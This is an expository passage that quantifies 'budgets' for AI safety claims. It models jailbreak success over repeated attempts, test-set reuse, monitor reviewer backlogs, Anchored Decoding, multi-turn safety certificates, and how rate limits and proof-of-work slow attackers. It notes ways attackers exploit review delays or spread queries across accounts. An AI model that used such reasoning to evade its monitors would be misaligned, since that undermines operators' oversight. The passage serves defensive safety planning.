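Suppose tests of a well-defended model suggest that the success rates of harmful requests follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 2,000. The average success rate for one attempt is then about 0.02%. When β is this large, the exact formula for the Beta model is very close to

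ASR@N ≈ 1 − [2,000 / (2,000 + N)]^0.4

This gives 2% at 100 attempts per request, 15% at 1,000 and 51% at 10,000. If the developer will tolerate 5%, the budget is about 270 attempts per request.

The simple formula for large N would be badly wrong here because β is 2,000. Each request behaves as if about 2,000 attempts on it had already failed, and the power law appears only when N is well above 2,000. Feng and colleagues report that common attacks usually have a β below 2, in which case the simple formula is accurate to about one percentage point from 20 attempts onwards.

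| Attempts per request | Nearly exact formula | Large-N formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9% | −231% |
| 1,000 | 15% | −32% |
| 2,270 | 26% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 47% |

A developer who used the large-N formula would set the budget at about 2,270 attempts and accept a 26% risk while believing it to be 5%. The anchored version, which starts from the measured rate at 100 attempts, overestimates the risk. It would allow only about 108 attempts and predict a 61% success rate at 1,000, four times the true figure. Feng and colleagues correct for such cases by replacing N in the power law with N + β + (α − 1)/2. The corrected formula is almost identical to the nearly exact one above.

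The answer also changes if the parameters are wrong.

| α | β | Average rate for one attempt | Attempts allowed at 5% | True risk at 270 attempts | True risk at 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2,000 | 0.02% | 274 | 4.9% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 2,000 | 0.04% | 132 | 9.6% | 76% |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 0.04% | 137 | 9.1% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 0.01% | 585 | 2.5% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 500 | 0.02% | 335 | 4.2% | 26% |

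At a 5% limit, the budget depends mostly on the average rate. The first and last rows have the same average and similar budgets, although their risks at 10,000 attempts are far apart. The union bound uses only the average and allows 5% / 0.02% = 250 attempts. The Beta model therefore adds little to a cautious budget. It becomes useful when the operator tolerates a high risk or wants to estimate the risk if an attacker exceeds the budget.

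An average rate this low is hard to measure. A test with 100 attempts at each of 159 requests would produce about three successes. If the attempts were independent, three successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 0.05%. A developer who planned for that rate would allow only about 100 attempts. Attempts at the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is greater.

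A limit of 270 attempts per request also doesn't cap a person's total attempts. Someone with 100 different harmful requests could make 27,000 attempts and expect about five successes. If the operator wants at most a 5% chance that this person gets any harmful answer, the union bound gives a limit of 250 attempts across all requests. A total limit is also easier to enforce, because the service doesn't have to decide whether two differently worded messages ask for the same thing. It still has to recognise when several accounts belong to the same person.

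### A test-set budget

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that keeps this kind of query budget for a hidden test set. A team specifies a condition, such as accuracy above 80%, and how many models it wants to test. The system then calculates how many labelled examples the team needs. Each time a developer submits a model, the system reports only whether it passed, and it raises an alarm when the team has used up the planned number of tests.

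Like Dwork and colleagues, Renggli and colleagues count the possible answer histories, of which there are at most 2^k after k pass-or-fail answers. For an error of at most τ, except with probability q, the system asks for

n = [k × ln 2 + ln(1/q)] / (2τ²)

examples. The table shows the requirement for 32 tests, roughly one per working day for a month and a half, with q set to 0.01%.

| What developers see | Examples for an error of 5 points | Examples for an error of 1 point |
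|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all 32 tests are over | 2,500 | 63,000 |
| Pass or fail after each test | 6,300 | 157,000 |
| Pass or fail, with a new test set each time | 81,000 | 2 million |

Each extra answer requires about 139 more examples at an error of five points, and about 3,500 at one point. A team that already has 10,000 examples can instead solve the formula for the number of tests. It can run 58 tests with an error of five points, 12 with an error of three points, and none with an error of two points.

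Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels practical, because two to four engineers can produce that many in a day at two seconds per label. Safety tests usually take longer to grade. If grading a refusal takes a minute, even 6,300 answers take about 105 hours.

The system has an option that needs fewer test examples. Developers see results only until a model first passes, and then the team must supply a new test set. This leaves only about 33 possible histories, so by the same counting the set needs about as many examples as it would if developers saw no results. The option suits a team that expects most of its attempts to fail and wants one reliable answer when a model succeeds.

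*A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021), a later account of the system, calls the worst-case assumption the system's main limitation. The formula protects against a developer who is trying to overfit. Since ordinary developers seem to overfit much less, the alarm will often come long before the scores become misleading. A team could reasonably treat an expired set as a warning during development and require a fresh one before publishing a safety claim.

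### A reviewer-hours budget

For a monitor, reviewers' time is often the scarce resource. Suppose a service has 20 reviewers who can each check 240 alarms a day, or 4,800 in total, and it reserves 800 of those checks for appeals. The monitor screens 5 million conversations a day and wrongly flags 0.07% of the harmless ones, producing about 3,500 false alarms. The remaining 500 checks are enough for the real cases and moderate growth. If traffic grows by 5% a month and there are few real cases, alarms will exceed the reviewers' capacity during the third month.

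The service can check 4,000 alarms a day, and unchecked alarms carry over to the next day. If alarms rise to 4,500 a day, the backlog grows by 500 a day and reaches 15,000 after 30 days. A new alarm then waits nearly four days for review. During that wait, an attacker who makes 200 attempts a day could make about 750 more, three times the refusal budget of 250. To keep the attacker within that budget, the service would have to review the first alarm within about 30 hours.

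The operator could instead suspend every flagged account until someone has checked it. But with a backlog of 15,000, nearly all the suspended customers would be innocent. The operator therefore needs a plan for when the queue starts to grow, such as hiring more reviewers, adding a second automatic check or raising the alarm threshold. If it raises the threshold, it has to measure the miss rate again.

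### Anchored Decoding: a budget for one answer

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applies an explicit budget within a single answer to stop a language model from copying copyrighted books. The method combines a safe model, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, with a risky model that is more capable but has probably memorised some copyrighted passages. The combined model stays as close as it can to the risky model without moving too far from the safe one.

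The budget K limits the combined model's total divergence from the safe model. Divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between a token's probability under the combined model and its probability under the safe model. If the combined model gives a token a probability of 50% and the safe model gives it 5%, the ratio is 10, and its natural logarithm is about 2.3.

The method divides K by the maximum answer length to get an allowance for each token, and carries any unused allowance forward. For example, if the allowance is 2 units per token and the first three tokens use 0.5 units each, the fourth token can use up to 6.5 units, which is the 8 granted so far minus the 1.5 already used. Carrying the allowance forward helps because the two models' predictions are similar for most ordinary words and differ sharply for a few.

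A prompt can also reduce the budget before the answer begins. If the risky model finds some words of the prompt much more predictable than the safe model does, the risky model may have memorised the source. The method averages the five largest differences and subtracts this average, called a debt, from the starting budget. With a debt of 5 units and an allowance of 2 per token, the first two tokens must come from the safe model alone, and the third has 1 unit available. He et al. added the debt because copying tended to begin early in an answer.

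The experiments tested six pairs of models on extracts from 16 copyrighted novels and checked factual accuracy on requests for biographies. In one pair, the risky model was Llama 3.1 70B and the safe model had 1.8 billion parameters. The table shows the best results among settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the risky and safe models.

| Method | Factual claims supported | Fluency, out of 5 |
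|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 9% | 3.0 |
| TokenSwap, the strongest rival | 44% | 3.8 |
| Anchored Decoding | 53% | 4.0 |

The combined model ran about 10% more slowly than the risky model alone. He and colleagues also compared ways of using the same budget. Carrying unused allowance forward to later tokens worked better than setting a fixed limit on each token or setting no limit until the total ran out. Operators who set budgets for users face a similar choice between daily limits and a single large allowance, but this experiment does not test whether the result applies to them.

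How well the guarantee protects a passage depends on how likely the safe model is to produce it. An allowance of 2 units per token over 200 tokens gives a K of 400. In a worst-case version of the method, no passage can then be more than e^400 times as likely as it would be from the safe model. If the safe model gives each token of a 200-token passage a probability of 0.1%, the chance of copying the passage is still negligible. If it gives each token 20%, the bound allows the passage to be copied every time. The method also assumes that the safe model was not trained on the protected text, but famous lines often appear in openly licensed pages. The method can also suppress rare facts that only the risky model learned.

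The budget covers one answer, so a user gets a new budget with each prompt. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) proved that near access-freeness, the type of guarantee that Anchored Decoding provides, can fail over many prompts. Cohen constructed a case in which every answer stays within a limit of k bits, yet each prompt in a fixed series recovers k bits of the training data. At 10 bits per answer, 800 prompts would recover about 1,000 characters. This is a worst case, and Cohen thinks the guarantee may still be useful in many natural settings. But a service that wanted to limit how much one person can copy would need a second budget that covers all the answers that person receives.

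### A certificate for one conversation

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, by Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), sets a budget for a conversation. If each turn is safe with probability at least p, given any safe conversation before it, then all k turns are safe with probability at least p^k.

| Safety per turn | Safety over 10 turns | Safety over 100 turns | Turns covered by a 99% guarantee |
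|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 10 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 100 |

The union bound gives almost the same budget: a 1% total risk divided by a 0.01% risk per turn is 100 turns.

Liu and colleagues also try to improve on plain multiplication. They sort conversations into clusters of similar states and estimate the model's safety separately for turns within a cluster and turns that move between clusters. In one example, the worst turn is 90% safe, so multiplication gives a guarantee of only 12% over 20 turns. If turns within a cluster are 98% safe and the conversation changes cluster three times, at 70% safety each time, the guarantee doubles to 24%.

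Their other refinement, safety persistence, looks less promising. It uses the probability β that a conversation stays safe and also keeps most of its distance from unsafe territory, and they say the guarantee improves when β is greater than p. But under their definitions β cannot exceed p, because every turn that meets both conditions is safe. Any apparent gain from persistence alone must come from errors in the estimates.

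The certificate covers an attacker who adapts every message to the conversation so far, but only if each message stays within a few characters of a reference message (five in the main tests). It does not cover an attacker who rephrases a request or gradually changes the subject.

The researchers tested six models with 150 harmful prompts. The highest certified probability of staying safe was 55% over five turns, or about 89% per turn, for GPT-4o. GPT-4o stayed safe in 78 of 100 trials of an attack that escalated gradually from harmless questions. LLaMA-2's certified probability fell from 36% over five turns to 2% over 20, while it stayed safe in 55% and 22% of trials, respectively. These models are old, but even the best result is far below 99.99% per turn. By the rule of three, confirming 99.99% would take about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the researchers used 100 samples per cluster.

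A limit on conversation length would also inconvenience honest users with long projects, who would have to start again and re-explain the background. Restarting wouldn't stop the person's total risk from growing. If each 100-turn conversation has a 99% guarantee, ten of them together have a guarantee of only about 90%.

### Renewing a budget

To set a refusal budget, the operator needs to patch the weakness and test the new version with attacks that weren't used to develop the patch. A budget of 250 attempts at 5% total risk requires a failure rate of at most 0.02% per attempt. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes about 15,000 independent attempts without a success.

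Resetting the count without patching the model does not renew the query budget. If a service allowed 270 attempts per request every month and left the model unchanged, an attacker could make 3,240 in a year. In the worked example, the attacker's chance of success would be 32%. Risk also adds up across versions even when each one is patched. A developer who promises a 5% risk per year and issues a new version every month can allow about 0.4% risk per version, or roughly 21 attempts per request.

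The operator can also update its estimates from real traffic, in which some requests receive many more attempts than others. Feng and colleagues simulated this by giving each request a random number of attempts, about 50 on average, and predicting the success rate at 200 attempts. For three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, scored by two judges, every prediction was within six percentage points of the true rate. Most were too low, so a budget based on them would need some safety margin.

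Renggli and colleagues recommend collecting a new test set and giving the old one to the developers, who can use it openly to improve their models. Scores on the two sets are comparable only if the new examples come from the same source as the old ones.

Resetting a query budget doesn't restore protection for facts already disclosed. An operator can replace a leaked password so that the old one stops working, but it can't replace a person's medical history or the recipe for a toxin. Apple's daily privacy allowance shows how resets can hide this lasting loss. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) urged the company to set sensible limits for both each day and the lifetime of a device. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues that what a privacy budget covers and how long the guarantee lasts matter more than the budget's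 exact size.

### When the budget is spent

Once the budget runs out, the operator can keep a strict limit only by refusing further queries. It can refuse all of them, or only those on the dangerous subject if it can recognise them. In the proposed advertising standard, a browser with no budget left sends an empty report, which looks like any other because the reports are encrypted, but a chatbot can't hide a refusal this way.

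Strict refusal is hardest on legitimate heavy users. Suppose a security company sends 10,000 queries a day and the service counts the 1% that look harmful as attempts. The company would use up a budget of 250 in two and a half days, although none of its staff had done anything wrong. If the service counted every query, the budget would last 36 minutes. Reviewers could restore the allowance after checking the flagged queries, but at two minutes each, this customer would take up more than three hours a day. Approved access with a separate budget would probably take less reviewer time for such customers, though the operator would accept more risk from them.

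A gentler option is to slow users down. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) make each user's computer solve a puzzle before it can read an answer. The service uses a measure from differential privacy to add up how much information an account has extracted, and makes the puzzles harder as the total rises. Each puzzle is to find a string whose digital fingerprint begins with a given number of zeros, and each additional zero doubles the expected work.

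In tests with image classifiers, people trying to copy a model used up their privacy budgets as much as seven times faster than ordinary users. The puzzles increased attackers' computation by up to 100 times and less than doubled that of ordinary users. But the ordinary users in these tests sent typical images in random order, so a legitimate researcher with unusual data might look more like an attacker and get harder puzzles. The method also tracks each account's privacy use separately, so someone who spread queries across many accounts would face easier puzzles.

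Human review lets the operator distinguish a researcher from an attacker before deciding what to do about an account. Clymer and colleagues describe a service that temporarily suspends an account, then warns the user, then bans the account if the suspicious requests continue. In the most serious cases, a person reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. Reviewers also have a limited budget, so a service that sends them every account that has used up its query budget may use up theirs too.

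If the operator keeps answering queries past the budget without renewing it, it should withdraw the claim. A developer could say that its tests supported a 5% limit for the first 250 attempts and that it makes no promise beyond that. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* similarly distinguishes between very large budgets that better methods could reduce and those of systems that can only be accurate by revealing exactly what they were supposed to protect. Calling the latter systems private would be "privacy-washing".
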